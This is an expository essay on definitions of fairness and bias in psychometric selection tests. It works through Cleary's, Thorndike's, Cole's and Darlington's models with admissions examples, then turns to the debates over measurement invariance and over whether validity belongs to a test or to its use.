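By this time psychometricians were using "bias" and "unfairness" for several different things. Flaugher (1973) separated two of them in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, a nontechnical account that *Educational Researcher* published in 1974. He wrote that test bias usually refers to the content of the questions, whereas fairness concerns how an institution uses the scores. Whether a test is biased therefore does not determine whether it is used fairly.

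Flaugher listed Cleary's definition among four models of fair selection, alongside Cole's, Thorndike's and Darlington's. This treats her definition as being about a test's use, whereas Hutchinson and Mitchell treat it as being about the test itself. Both classifications are defensible. Her definition needs no cutoff, but psychometricians also turned it into an admissions rule, under which a college predicts each applicant's grades as accurately as possible and admits those with the highest predictions. Following that rule requires a cutoff, because the college has to stop admitting applicants at some point.

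### Putting a value on selection

Darlington rejected all four of his correlational definitions in the same paper that set them out. He suggested that psychometricians look for "cultural optimality" instead of "cultural fairness". Cultural optimality would depend on a policy decision: an institution would first decide how much performance on the criterion it was willing to give up to select a member of a particular group. He called this amount k.

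The institution replaces the criterion Y with Y − kA, where A is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. Subtracting k from the criterion scores of group A has the same effect as adding k to those of group B. Suppose the predicted grade average is 0.5 + 0.04R in both groups and the college sets k at half a grade point. A member of group B is then as desirable as a member of group A with a score 12.5 points higher, since 0.04 × 12.5 = 0.5. The cutoffs differ by 12.5 points regardless of how many places the college has. If k is zero, the college admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades.

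Hutchinson and Mitchell classify this proposal, like the rest of Darlington's, as a judgement about the test. This fits the formula, since the best test is the one whose scores correlate most strongly with Y − kA, which doesn't involve a cutoff. But the institution chooses k, and two colleges that choose different values may disagree about which of two tests is better, even if they have identical applicants. Darlington's criterion is therefore independent of the cutoff but still partly a property of the use, because it depends on the institution's values.

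Others soon accepted that choosing among definitions meant choosing among values. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that a person's value system is "deeply involved" in judging what is fair use. Linn wrote in 1976 that the models had built-in values and that psychometricians needed to deal with those values explicitly.

Petersen and Novick were dissatisfied for a more technical reason. A psychometrician can state Thorndike's idea in terms of selecting people who would succeed or rejecting people who would fail. Neither version seems more natural, yet they can give opposite answers. With 70 places, the college in the example selects 0.86 people per potential success in group A and only 0.33 in group B, so by the first version group B is worse off. It rejects 40 people from group A, where 30 would fail, and 90 from group B, where 70 would fail. That is 1.33 rejections per potential failure in group A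 and 1.29 in group B, so by the second version group A is slightly worse off.

When base rates differ, the two versions agree only if the college selects exactly as many people from each group as would succeed there. In the example, this requires 100 places. Camilli describes Cole's and Linn's definitions as inconsistent in the same way. Einhorn and Bass's rule does not have this problem, because people with equal chances of success also have equal chances of failure.

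Petersen and Novick proposed treating selection instead as a problem of maximizing expected utility, an approach Petersen developed separately in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (1976). The institution assigns a utility to each of four outcomes: selecting someone who succeeds, selecting someone who fails, rejecting someone who would have succeeded, and rejecting someone who would have failed. These utilities may differ between groups. The institution then weights each utility by the probability of its outcome and sets the cutoffs that give the largest expected total.

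Suppose the college with 70 places cares only about how many of its entrants succeed, but counts a success from group B as worth w successes from group A. A high scorer from group A has an expected value of 0.9, and a middle scorer from group B has an expected value of 0.5w. If w is 1.5, the college still admits 60 people from group A and 10 from group B. Once w exceeds 1.8, the middle scorer from group B has the higher expected value, and the college admits 30 from group A and 40 from group B. The test is the same in both cases, so anyone who objects to the result can dispute the value of w.

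Novick and Petersen thought that society should attach high utility to equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage. Camilli considers their approach clearly desirable but hard to carry out, because people may disagree about the utilities. He illustrates this with *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 Supreme Court case about race-conscious admissions at the University of Michigan Law School, a practice the Court turned against two decades later. The majority valued a diverse class for its educational benefits. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that the school wanted a marginally better education without giving up its elite status, and that the state had no pressing need for either.

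### Three ethical positions

John Hunter and Frank Schmidt set out the underlying disagreement in 1976. They distinguished three ethical positions:

- *Unqualified individualism.* An institution should select the people with the best predicted performance and use any information that improves the prediction, including group membership.
- *Qualified individualism.* It should select by predicted performance but refuse to use group membership, even if that makes the predictions worse.
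- *Quotas.* It should give each group a share of the places.

These positions are incompatible. Suppose two applicants have the same score, but the regression line for group A predicts a grade average of 2.75 and the line for group B predicts 2.25. An unqualified individualist will prefer the applicant from group A. A qualified individualist will treat them as equals, and a supporter of quotas will want to know how many places each group already has. Hunter and Schmidt regarded Thorndike's definition as a kind of quota in which the base rates determine each group's share.

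They also argued that psychometricians could not define fair use without analyzing causes. Suppose that at two firms, workers from group B get lower ratings from their supervisors than workers from group A with the same test scores. At the first firm they have had less training, and at the second the supervisors mark them down out of prejudice. If the scores and ratings are the same at both firms, every formula in this section will give the same result for both. Yet if both firms lower their predictions for group B, the first is forecasting real performance, while the second is passing its supervisors' prejudice on to new applicants. Like Cleary's definition, the formulas take the criterion as given, and Thorndike himself had warned about this simplification in 1971.

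### The end of the debate

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its spring 1976 issue to fair selection, opening with a long article by Petersen and Novick. After that, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research into mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped. They attribute this partly to uncertainty about when to prefer one competing definition to another, and partly to a preoccupation with identifying fairness unambiguously, which drew the work away from the practical needs of politics and the law. Novick and Petersen had complained in the 1976 issue that the definitions obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people.

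In 2001 Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that the research begun in the late 1960s had "results that were ultimately disappointing". It had produced no generally accepted way to determine whether a test is fair, and the public and the profession often disagreed about what fairness was.

A kinder reading is that the work on formulas had gone as far as it could, and the remaining decisions were for colleges, employers and legislators to make. This follows if Darlington, Thorndike, Linn, and Petersen and Novick were right, since by 1976 they had all concluded that statistics could not settle which definition to use. Flaugher (1977) saw the work this way in *The Many Definitions of Test Bias*, writing that research on selection models and on bias in the criterion was "leading us to examine our own value systems". Psychometricians who wanted a question they could answer with data could instead study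 biased test items, since methods for finding them were developing at the same time.

### Objections to the use position

Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist, argued in 1980 that every selection rule except unqualified individualism is a quota. Camilli summarizes three complaints that go with this view: quotas violate the American ideal of fairness to individuals, reinforce the stereotype that some groups have less potential, and waste scarce places that would do more good if they went to the most talented.

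Camilli finds these complaints incomplete. The argument from waste depends on the assumptions that everyone accepts one measure of benefit and that the people selected will use their talents for society. He also cites Linda Wightman's research on American law schools, which found that between 72% and 88% of the minority students whom the schools would have rejected on numbers alone went on to pass the bar examination. This is good evidence that strict selection by score excludes many people who can succeed. It is weaker evidence about the applicants the schools rejected, because the schools had presumably seen something besides the numbers in those they admitted.

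A more general objection is that the use position makes fairness relative to the user's values. Two colleges could use the same test, with the same cutoffs, on identical applicants, and one would be acting fairly by its own value of k while the other was not. A rejected applicant would have to learn what the college wanted before she could say whether it had wronged her. Defenders of the use position can reply that selecting the applicants with the highest predicted grades is also a choice of values, which Cole thought suited the institution better than the applicant. This reply shows that the older approach is no more neutral, but it does not give the applicant a standard independent of the college's wishes.

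Test makers also object on practical grounds that if only uses are fair or unfair, a company that sells one test to hundreds of colleges has nothing to certify, because it doesn't control the cutoffs or the values behind them. Zieky, in Dorans and Cook's volume, advises test designers to define fairness as validity for the different groups in the test's intended population. A test maker can collect evidence of that validity, although Zieky warns that there is no way to prove a test fair.

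Zieky's advice leaves open who should object when a college or employer misuses a sound test. He and Cole wrote in 2001 that the public saw such misuse as a primary fairness concern, but that their own profession had struggled to work out its responsibility and had generally not acted strongly against the misuse.

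## Fair tests used unfairly and biased tests used fairly

A college can use a test unfairly by both Thorndike's and Cole's definitions even if the test satisfies Cleary's condition. It can also use a test that violates that condition and still be fair by both definitions. Cole worked through an example of each, which she called case A and case B, in the report that introduced her own definition. She modelled both on Thorndike's examples.

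In both cases, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Within each group, scores and grades are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. Both are scaled so that the majority has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The minority's average score is −1. An applicant succeeds if her grades would be above 0. The cases differ only in the grades that minority applicants would earn.

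### Case B: a fair test

In case B, the minority's average grade is −0.5, as the majority's regression line predicts for an average score of −1. A single line, 0.5R, therefore fits both groups, and the test satisfies Cleary's condition. The base rate is 31% in the minority and 50% in the majority.

A college that wants the highest predicted grades will admit everyone who scores at least 0.71, regardless of group. The table compares this policy with three others that fill the same 100 places. Each cell gives the minority's figure, then the majority's. The last column uses Darlington's rule with k set to favor the minority by half a standard deviation of grades. The true positive rates and positive predictive values follow from Cole's assumptions.

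| | One cutoff | Thorndike's rule | Cole's rule | Darlington's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.11 / 0.78 | −0.02 / 0.81 | −0.16 / 0.84 |
| Selection rate | 4.5% / 23.9% | 13.3% / 21.6% | 16.4% / 20.9% | 20% / 20% |
| True positive rate | 10% / 37% | 27% / 34% | 32% / 32% | 38% / 31% |
| Positive predictive value | 74% / 76% | 63% / 77% | 61% / 78% | 59% / 78% |

With one cutoff, the college will probably notice nothing wrong, because the entrants from the two groups succeed at nearly the same rate. But it admits 3 of the roughly 31 minority applicants who could succeed, and 73 of the 200 such majority applicants. At this cutoff, a capable applicant is about three and a half times as likely to get in if she belongs to the majority.

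A defender of the single cutoff can object that Cole's rule rejects some applicants who are more likely to succeed than others it admits. A minority applicant with a score of 0, who has an even chance of success, gets a place, and a majority applicant with a score of 0.8, who has a 68% chance, does not. But the success rate among the college's 100 entrants would fall only slightly under Cole's rule, from about 76% to about 75%. The drop was larger in some of her other cases, but even in the worst case the rate fell only from 88% to 81%.

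### Case A: a biased test

In case A, minority applicants score one standard deviation lower than majority applicants on average but would earn the same average grades. The majority's line is still 0.5R, but the minority's is 0.5 + 0.5R. A common line would underpredict the minority's grades, so the test is biased by Cleary's definition.

If the college used a common cutoff of 0.71 anyway, it would select 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority, as in case B, because the scores are the same. The selection rates would not show which of the two tests was biased, but the grades would. In case A, a minority applicant at the cutoff has an 84% chance of success and a majority applicant has a 66% chance. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which proposes a measure of such gaps between groups at the same score, explains that they make decisions based on the score "systematically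 less justified for one group than the other".

A college that knows about the two regression lines can correct for the gap by setting a cutoff of −0.158 for the minority and 0.842 for the majority. It then admits 20% of each group. Everyone it admits has at least a 69% chance of success, which satisfies Einhorn and Bass. The selection rates are in proportion to the base rates, as Thorndike required, and 31% of the capable applicants in each group get in, as Cole required. The college also gets the 100 applicants with the highest predicted grades. Thorndike had this kind of case in mind when, as Hutchinson and Mitchell explain, he argued that a common regression line is not important because a college can select fairly with different lines and cutoffs.

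The definitions agree here because the groups have the same base rate and the test predicts equally well in both. In another of Cole's cases, minority students have lower grades, and the test predicts those grades less well. A college that uses separate regression lines will admit nobody from the minority, although 15.9% of the group could succeed. Correcting a test's bias as Cleary defines it can therefore leave selection just as unfair by Cole's definition.

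Cole also warned that case A was very rare in studies of racial and ethnic minorities, especially in college admissions. Case B was closer to what Cleary and others had found. Women are a better real-world example of case A, because equations used for both men and women tend to underpredict women's grades.

### Equal measurement, unequal errors

Measurement invariance, the other main test-level criterion, does not guarantee fair selection either. An invariant test gives people of equal ability the same chance of reaching any cutoff, but if groups differ in average ability, a college that uses the test will generally make mistakes at different rates in different groups. Several other researchers expected equal rates when Borsboom and colleagues asked them.

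In the earlier example, ability averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5. If people with an ability of at least 60 are suitable for a course, and the college admits anyone who scores at least 60, the results for 1,000 applicants from each group are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
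| Suitable, admitted | 426 | 124 |
| Suitable, rejected | 74 | 35 |
| Unsuitable, admitted | 74 | 61 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 426 | 780 |
| Share admitted among the suitable | 85% | 78% |
| Share rejected among the unsuitable | 85% | 93% |
| Share suitable among those admitted | 85% | 67% |
| Share unsuitable among those rejected | 85% | 96% |

Borsboom and colleagues call a procedure *selection invariant* if these four percentages are the same in every group. They correspond to the true positive rate, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value, but with ability in place of the later outcome. In this example all four differ between the groups, even though the test is measurement invariant and the cutoff is the same for everyone.

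This happens because measurement error mostly changes the result for people near the cutoff. In either group, a person with an ability of 62 has a 34% chance of scoring below 60, while a person with an ability of 70 has only a 2% chance. Among suitable applicants, 58% of group B have an ability less than five points above the cutoff, compared with 38% of group A, so error excludes a larger share of group B. Among unsuitable applicants, 38% of group A are within five points of the cutoff, compared with 18% of group B, so error admits a larger share of group A.

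Borsboom and colleagues simplify the argument by assuming two levels of ability, both high enough to make a person suitable. At the lower level 16% of people fail the test, and at the higher level 2% do, whatever their group. If 80% of one group is at the lower level and 20% at the higher, about 13% of that group will fail. If the other group has the reverse proportions, about 5% of it will fail. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every subgroup changes or disappears in the combined data.

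To see how large the differences might be in practice, Borsboom and colleagues simulated two equally large groups whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart, and selected either the top 5% or the top 25% of both groups combined. The share of suitable people who were selected differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. With less reliable tests, the share of selected people who were suitable differed by as much as 20 points. The SAT is usually more reliable than those tests in the general population, but students choose where to apply partly by their scores, so the applicants to any one college are more alike, and random error accounts for more of the variation in their scores.

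*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected the original paper's result for groups whose abilities vary by different amounts, and proved the conflict under weaker assumptions. Ability need not be normally distributed, as long as its distribution has the same shape in both groups and belongs to a broad family that includes the normal. The test can be of any kind, as long as the chance of passing rises with ability. If the groups differ only in average ability, a smaller share of those admitted from the less able group will always be suitable. Suitable members of that group will also have a lower chance of admission, except under certain distributions, where the chances are equal.

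These results are about real differences in ability, and a gap in scores does not prove that such a difference exists. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's guidelines, warns that it is often unclear whether a gap reflects a real difference or a biased measure, and that it may usually reflect some of each (quoted in Suk, 2026, *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*). If ability had the same distribution in both groups, a measurement-invariant test with a single cutoff would give equal error rates.

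The college in the example could remove one of the disparities by lowering the cutoff for group B to about 58.4. It would then admit 85% of suitable applicants from each group. But the share of suitable people among those admitted from group B would fall from 67% to 60%, and an applicant with an ability of exactly 60 would have a 63% chance of admission in group B and a 50% chance in group A. Many people consider it unfair to treat equally able applicants differently in this way, and the law may forbid it.

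The statistician Howard Wainer thinks that whether to take group membership into account depends on the purpose of the test. In a comment that Borsboom and colleagues quote, he distinguishes tests used to measure people from tests used as contests. He would consider group membership when choosing a child's course of study or diagnosing a disease, if it made the estimate more accurate, but not when deciding which of two applicants gets a place. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree but point out a danger in using the same cutoff for everyone. If more of the students admitted from a minority group turn out to be unsuited to the course, other people may notice and become prejudiced against the whole group.

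### Equal prediction, unequal measurement

Case B is a fair test by Cleary's definition but may well be biased by the standard of measurement invariance. Suppose that grades depend on ability in the same way in both groups, that scores and grades are related only through ability, and that ability accounts for 80% of the variance in scores within each group. The correlation between ability and scores is then the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. Since scores and grades correlate at 0.5, ability and grades must correlate at 0.5 / 0.89, or about 0.56.

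The minority's grades are half a standard deviation lower. Their average ability would have to be 0.5 / 0.56, or about 0.89, standard deviations lower to produce that gap. This would lower their scores by 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8, standard deviations, but their scores are a full standard deviation lower. The remaining 0.2 is measurement bias, meaning that a minority applicant will on average score 0.2 standard deviations below a majority applicant of the same ability. Case B would be free of this bias only if the test measured ability without error.

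Millsap demonstrated this conflict in 1997. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complains that psychologists kept treating equal regression lines as evidence that a test is unbiased. The 1999 edition of the *Standards* still reported a "broadly accepted definition" by which a test has no bias if the regression equations are the same. A year later, Hunter and Schmidt concluded from the regression evidence that "the issue of test bias is scientifically dead". Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, had already concluded that investigators who rely only on observed measures, such as scores and grades, cannot generally establish whether a test has measurement bias.

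*High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) examined both kinds of invariance in the same data, the records of black, Hispanic and white students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. From the students' high school grades and their scores on three parts of the SAT, the researchers estimated a common factor, the ability that all four measures seem to share. They then checked whether students with the same standing on this factor got the same SAT scores. On the mathematics part, black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than comparable white students. This difference was statistically significant in 74.5% of the cohorts (each cohort is one year's entrants at one college), and the difference between Hispanic and white students was significant in 29.9%. The researchers found no such pattern on the writing part.

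By this standard the mathematics test was biased against black students, while studies of grades generally find that SAT scores overpredict how well black students will do. An investigator could therefore report bias in either direction, depending on whether she compared scores with grades or with the common factor. Measurement error explains some of the disagreement. When Culpepper and colleagues allowed for it, nearly a quarter of the significant differences in the height of the regression lines were no longer significant. However, their method for detecting measurement bias assumes that at least one of the four measures is free of bias, so it could miss a disadvantage that affected all of them.

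### How the test limits its use

Whether a test is fair therefore does not determine whether its use is fair, or the reverse. Someone who thinks fairness belongs to the test can accept this and still argue that a test's properties limit how it can be used fairly. In case A, the college needs to know how far apart the regression lines are before it can set the right cutoffs, and it can learn this only from a study of the test. Without that study, a common cutoff would look as reasonable in case A as in case B.

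There are also kinds of bias that no cutoff can correct. Meredith (1993) argues in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* that fairness in hiring and admissions requires strict invariance (the same constant, weight and error in every group). This seems too demanding when only the constant differs. If a test scores everyone in group B five points too low, a college can restore equal chances for equally able people by lowering that group's cutoff by five points.

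Suppose instead that the random error has a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B, and the cutoff is 60. A person with an ability of 65 has an 84% chance of passing in group A but only a 69% chance in group B. A person with an ability of 55 has a 16% chance in group A and a 31% chance in group B. Lowering group B's cutoff to 55 would raise the more able person's chance to 84%, the same as in group A, but it would also raise the less able person's chance to 50%. No cutoff for group B will match group A at both levels of ability, so somebody has to improve the test to give equally able people equal chances.

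In 2004, Roger Millsap and Oi-Man Kwok compared the accuracy of selection under different degrees of measurement bias. They found that the more a test departed from invariance, the more its accuracy differed between groups. Lai and Zhang (2021), who build on their method, are surprised that so few others have studied how such departures affect the accuracy of decisions, since institutions so often use tests to make decisions.

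A better test can also reduce the disparities that remain under measurement invariance. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving anyone who scores close to the cutoff, from either group, additional questions of about that difficulty. This makes scores more precise where errors do the most harm, and equally able people still have equal chances. The differences in error rates would shrink but not disappear. The test maker would also have to know the cutoff, and a college with 10 places would need different questions from a college with 90.

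## Whether validity belongs to a test or to an interpretation

Many test makers, like Zieky, treat fairness as validity for every group that takes a test. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) defines fairness by how far the conclusions and decisions that people base on scores are valid for different groups. In *How Do We Go About Investigating Test Fairness?* (2010), the language-testing researcher Xiaoming Xi calls it "comparable validity for all relevant groups". On definitions like these, fairness belongs to whatever validity belongs to, whether that is the test itself or only the conclusions and decisions based on its scores. Psychometricians were arguing about which of these can be valid before Cleary proposed her definition of bias.

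### From the test to the interpretation

Between about 1920 and 1950, psychometricians usually judged a test by its correlation with a criterion. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in Lorrie Shepard, *Evaluating Test Validity*, 1993). But a test and a criterion may correlate for the wrong reason, for instance because an examiner and a supervisor both mark people down for their accents. Other psychometricians of the time paid more attention to purpose. Edward Cureton wrote in 1951 that a test used for several purposes might have high validity for one and low validity for another (cited in Shepard, *Evaluating test validity*, 2016).

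Lee Cronbach summed up this view in 1971: "One validates, not a test, but an interpretation of data". In 1989 Samuel Messick of ETS extended the view to decisions, defining validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support "the adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores".

Validation is much harder when it includes the actions based on test scores. Some schools use readiness tests to decide which children should wait a year before starting regular kindergarten. In her 1993 article, Shepard argues that a correlation between scores and later schoolwork would not validate this use. Validating it requires evidence that low-scoring children who wait do better than they would have done without waiting. The comparisons available when she wrote showed no academic benefit and some emotional harm.

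The American testing profession adopted the same general view in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish these guidelines jointly. The 1985 edition states that an investigator validates particular inferences from scores, not the test itself. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which theory and evidence support "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses".

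Michael Kane turned this definition into a procedure. Someone who wants to use a test writes out the claims that lead from the score to the decision and then gathers evidence for them, starting with the most important. In an example of Kane's that Shepard retells, a college uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college is making at least four assumptions:

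- Students need algebra to do well in calculus.
- The test covers the algebra they need.
- The remedial course teaches it.
- Students with high scores would not also do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first.

The last assumption is easy to miss. If the remedial course helped everyone equally, the college would have no reason to sort students by their scores, even if the test predicted calculus grades very well.

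These assumptions may also hold for one group and fail for another. Suppose that students in either group who score below 50 have a 40% chance of passing calculus if they take it immediately. The remedial course raises that chance to 70% in group A but doesn't change it in group B, because the course meets in the evening, when many members of group B are at work. The test predicts equally well for both groups how students would do if they went straight into calculus, so it satisfies Cleary's condition for that criterion. Yet the placement is valid only for group A, and low scorers in group B lose a semester without improving their chance of passing. If the college moves the course to the morning and group B's pass rate also rises to 70%, the placement becomes fair, although the test, scores and cutoff are unchanged.

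### Cole's three levels of inference

In her paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which grew out of a 1989 consultation, Cole distinguished three levels of inference from a score. At the first level, we infer something about the person now, for example that a student is weak in algebra. At the second, we infer what will happen if we act on the score, for example that a remedial course will help. At the third, we expect some distant benefit, for example that students will become more productive adults. Cole noted that educators rarely check such expectations. When a second-level inference is wrong, the fault may lie in the test or in the intervention, as it did for the college in the example, which needed to change the hours of its course.

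Cole considered fairness a necessary condition of validity, and bias a kind of invalidity that affects particular groups. Flaugher had separated biased tests from unfair uses, but Cole used "biased" and "unfair" as synonyms in this paper. She could do so because, as her height example shows, the unfairness must come from the inference. The same measurements are fair for comparing heights but unfair for filling a job in which height is irrelevant.

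Cole applied the same reasoning to tests. If tenth graders outscore seventh graders in mathematics, we can reasonably infer that they know more mathematics, but not that they are better at learning it. She thought that a gap in SAT scores might support the inference that black students were on average less well prepared for college than white students, but could not support the inference that the two groups would have had different prospects with the same schooling, because their schooling had differed.

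A federal court in California had to judge a second-level inference in *Larry P. v. Riles*. A school district argued that black children who scored below 75 on an IQ test would not benefit from regular classes and belonged in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". In 1972 the court stopped the district from using IQ tests to place black children in those classes. Shepard comments that the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence in some other context but was not valid for deciding which children could benefit from a regular classroom. Ten years later, a National Research Council panel that included Messick examined why these classes contained so many minority children and boys. By the panel's reasoning, as Shepard explains it, no test could be valid for placing children in special classes if the classes did them no good.

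### Validity as a property of the test

That conclusion has the awkward consequence that a test could lose its validity for placement because a school hired bad teachers. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Gregory Cizek quotes a similar objection that William Mehrens made in 1997. Mehrens argued that whether a man's high PSA reading accurately indicates prostate cancer is a separate question from what any treatment will do to him.

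In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition leaves out consequences. A kitchen scale is valid for measuring weight because heavier things push it down further, however the cook uses the reading. On this definition, validity is a property of the test, but always in relation to some attribute, since the same scale is not valid for measuring freshness.

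This definition also separates validity from evidence. Messick (1990) argues in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that new findings can strengthen or undermine a test's existing validity. Borsboom and his co-authors hold that findings can only change what we know about it. Their view seems closer to how people think about fairness. When a bad test puts a child in the wrong class, the child is wronged at the time, even if nobody collects the evidence until years later. But this doesn't show that validity belongs to the test, because an interpretation can also be wrong before anyone discovers the mistake.

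The definition also does not place fairness in the test. Borsboom and colleagues accept that someone can call a test valid without claiming "reliability, predictive adequacy, or absence of bias". In the earlier example, the difficult English in a mathematics test lowered group B's scores by about 5 points. Differences in mathematical ability still cause differences in scores within both groups, so the test is a valid measure of mathematical ability and is also biased. Anyone who adopts this definition needs a separate account of fairness, and Borsboom helped to supply one in his 2008 paper with Romeijn and Wicherts on measurement and selection invariance.

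Shepard objects that scores usually have several causes. If scores on an intelligence test depended partly on practice with similar questions, she thinks we would dispute its validity, and she argues that the definition works only when the attribute explains all the variation in scores. The definition's wording does not require this, since it does not exclude other causes. But without that requirement, some very poor tests would count as valid, such as one where ability explained 5% of the variation in scores and coaching explained the rest.

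Borsboom and his co-authors can reply that such a test is valid but bad, and they suggest a term like "overall quality" for everything their definition omits. Shepard answers that psychometricians have already taught courts, officials and parents to use the word "valid", and that most of these people take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. She argues that using the same word to give them a narrower assurance would be a "bait-and-switch".

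The philosophical paper *Valid for What?* argues that validity cannot be independent of context, because researchers with different purposes need instruments with different properties. Two of Shepard's examples show how this could apply to testing. A placement test needs to be especially precise near the cutoff, while a test for comparing countries has to suit all their curricula. A defender of Borsboom's view can reply that these requirements affect how useful a test is, not what it measures.

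Her other example is harder to answer in this way. Suppose researchers want to know whether phonics-only lessons teach children to read better, and their reading test has questions on phonics and vocabulary but none on comprehension. Shepard would call the test an invalid measure of reading for that purpose. The defender has to say that it never measured reading, only some of the skills involved, and must therefore decide what "reading" includes. Shepard thinks that decision already depends on why people care about reading.

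### Separating meaning from use

Cizek agrees with Cronbach that validity belongs to interpretations. In *Defining and distinguishing validity* (2012), he proposes using the word only for the question of what scores mean. He keeps the question of whether to use the scores for a particular purpose, but calls it *justification*.

Suppose a state requires students to pass a biology examination to graduate. Evidence that the questions match the biology curriculum helps to show what the scores mean, but it does not show that the state should withhold diplomas from students who fail. If the requirement leads more students to stay in school, that may help to justify it, but it is not evidence that the questions match the curriculum. Cizek holds that a use can be justified only if the scores mean what they are supposed to mean, but that this is never enough by itself.

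His division puts some kinds of fairness on each side. Under the meaning of scores he lists reviews of questions for bias and correlations with criterion variables. Under justification he lists false positive and false negative rates and differences in impact between groups. This is close to the distinction between test-level and use-level criteria, because calculating the error rates requires a cutoff. In the calculus example, the scores mean the same thing whether the remedial course meets in the morning or the evening, but the justification for placing members of group B in it changes. The division also answers the complaint that a test company would have nothing to certify if fairness belonged to uses. The company could vouch for the meaning of the scores, and each college would have to justify what it did with them.

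Cizek admits that the consequences of a test occasionally reveal what its scores mean. He cites an experiment described by Guion in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. When they worked very close to the line, the men, whose arms were longer on average, were too cramped to move quickly. Their higher failure rate showed that the task measured arm length as well as packing speed. Cizek calls such cases rare. They still matter for fairness, because a gap between groups often prompts an examiner to look for a flaw, as with Cole's left-handed students.

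Shepard objects that an investigator cannot establish what scores mean without knowing how they will be used. For example, an investigator who checks a test against the curriculum has to choose which curriculum. It should be the new one if a district wants to measure its progress toward new state standards, but the old one if the district will withhold diplomas from students taught under the old standards. Cizek can accept much of this, since he wants a separate validation for each intended interpretation. He and Shepard disagree more sharply about decision rules. She describes research as supporting the validity of the SAT for college selection "so long as it is not used for strict, top-down selection". By her usage, a college could make an SAT-based decision invalid just by changing its admissions rule. Cizek would say that the meaning of the scores had not changed and that the college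 had adopted an unjustified policy.

Cizek also complains that nobody has produced the single overall judgment of meaning and use that Messick called for. Shepard replies that Cizek is looking for one publication, when the evidence comes from programmes of research such as the work on special education. She concedes that complete examples are uncommon.

### Fairness and justice in language testing

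People who test second languages have also argued about whether fairness is part of validity at all. Banerjee, in *Test Fairness in Second Language Assessment* (2016), summarizes the three views that Xi identified:

- *Fairness is separate from validity.* The 1988 Code of Fair Testing Practices in Education and ETS's own standards treat it as a quality of its own.
- *Fairness includes validity and goes beyond it.* Antony Kunnan's version adds access to the test, the conditions in which people take it, absence of bias and social consequences.
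- *Fairness is directly linked to validity.* Cole and Warren Willingham took this view in 1997, when they defined fairness as comparable validity for all individuals and groups.

Someone who agrees with Kunnan could accept Borsboom's definition, which places validity in the test, and still hold that fairness depends partly on consequences. A person who defines fairness as comparable validity cannot consistently hold both views.

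Xi adopted a version of the last view but thought none of the three gave investigators a way to decide which evidence to look for first. She proposed using Kane's method and asking, at each step from the test questions to the decision, why the reasoning might fail for a particular group. When examiners score the answers, for example, one group may lose marks because a question requires knowledge that has nothing to do with the language. At the last step, the investigator asks whether the scores are useful and appropriate for the decision. On this approach, an investigator has to check both the test and its use for unfairness.

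In 2011, Tim McNamara and Kerry Ryan gave the two kinds of problem different names, using *fairness* for the technical quality of a test and *justice* for its values and social uses. Pill, Frost and Macqueen (2024), in *Fairness and justice in language testing*, connect this distinction with a table in which Messick divides validity by interpretation and use, and by evidence and consequences. Shepard considers the table a mistake because it encouraged people to separate what Messick wanted to keep together.

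A review on LINGUIST List of a later book by McNamara and two colleagues gives whether an examiner's language background affects the marks as an example of a question of fairness, and whether Australia should use IELTS, an international English test, to decide who can become a citizen as an example of a question of justice. The question of justice would remain even if every examiner marked perfectly. Ryan points out in Inside Story that Australia had required some knowledge of English for citizenship since 1949, and that the citizenship test it later introduced was supposed to change only how officials checked that knowledge. An objection to that test therefore has to concern more than the requirement to know English.

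McNamara's work on the Occupational English Test, which is for health professionals who want to work abroad, shows that questions of justice can also arise within a test. Pill and colleagues report that he had long doubted marking criteria that overlook what matters to people in the profession. In a later project, language researchers and clinical educators revised the speaking criteria to better reflect how health professionals need to talk with patients. Examiners could have applied the old criteria with perfect consistency and still passed or failed the wrong people. Because McNamara and Ryan counted the values built into a test as a matter of justice, their distinction does not quite match the one between a test and its use.

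### Fairness in the *Standards*

In the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025), Anne Davidson compares the last two editions of the *Standards*. She reads the 1999 edition as leaving most questions of fairness to public policy because there was little or no agreement about what fairness was. As she paraphrases it, developers only had to build the test, and users had to judge whether it was fair for their purpose. The 2014 edition gave developers more responsibility and made fairness a foundational topic alongside validity and reliability. It also combined into one chapter material that earlier editions had spread across several, and called fairness "a fundamental validity issue", in a passage quoted by De Lisle, who teaches educational measurement at the University of the West Indies.

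The contrast may be less sharp than Davidson suggests. Xi had already placed the 1999 edition among the works that link fairness directly to validity, because it called for several kinds of evidence of fairness. The change in who has to act on fairness is clearer.

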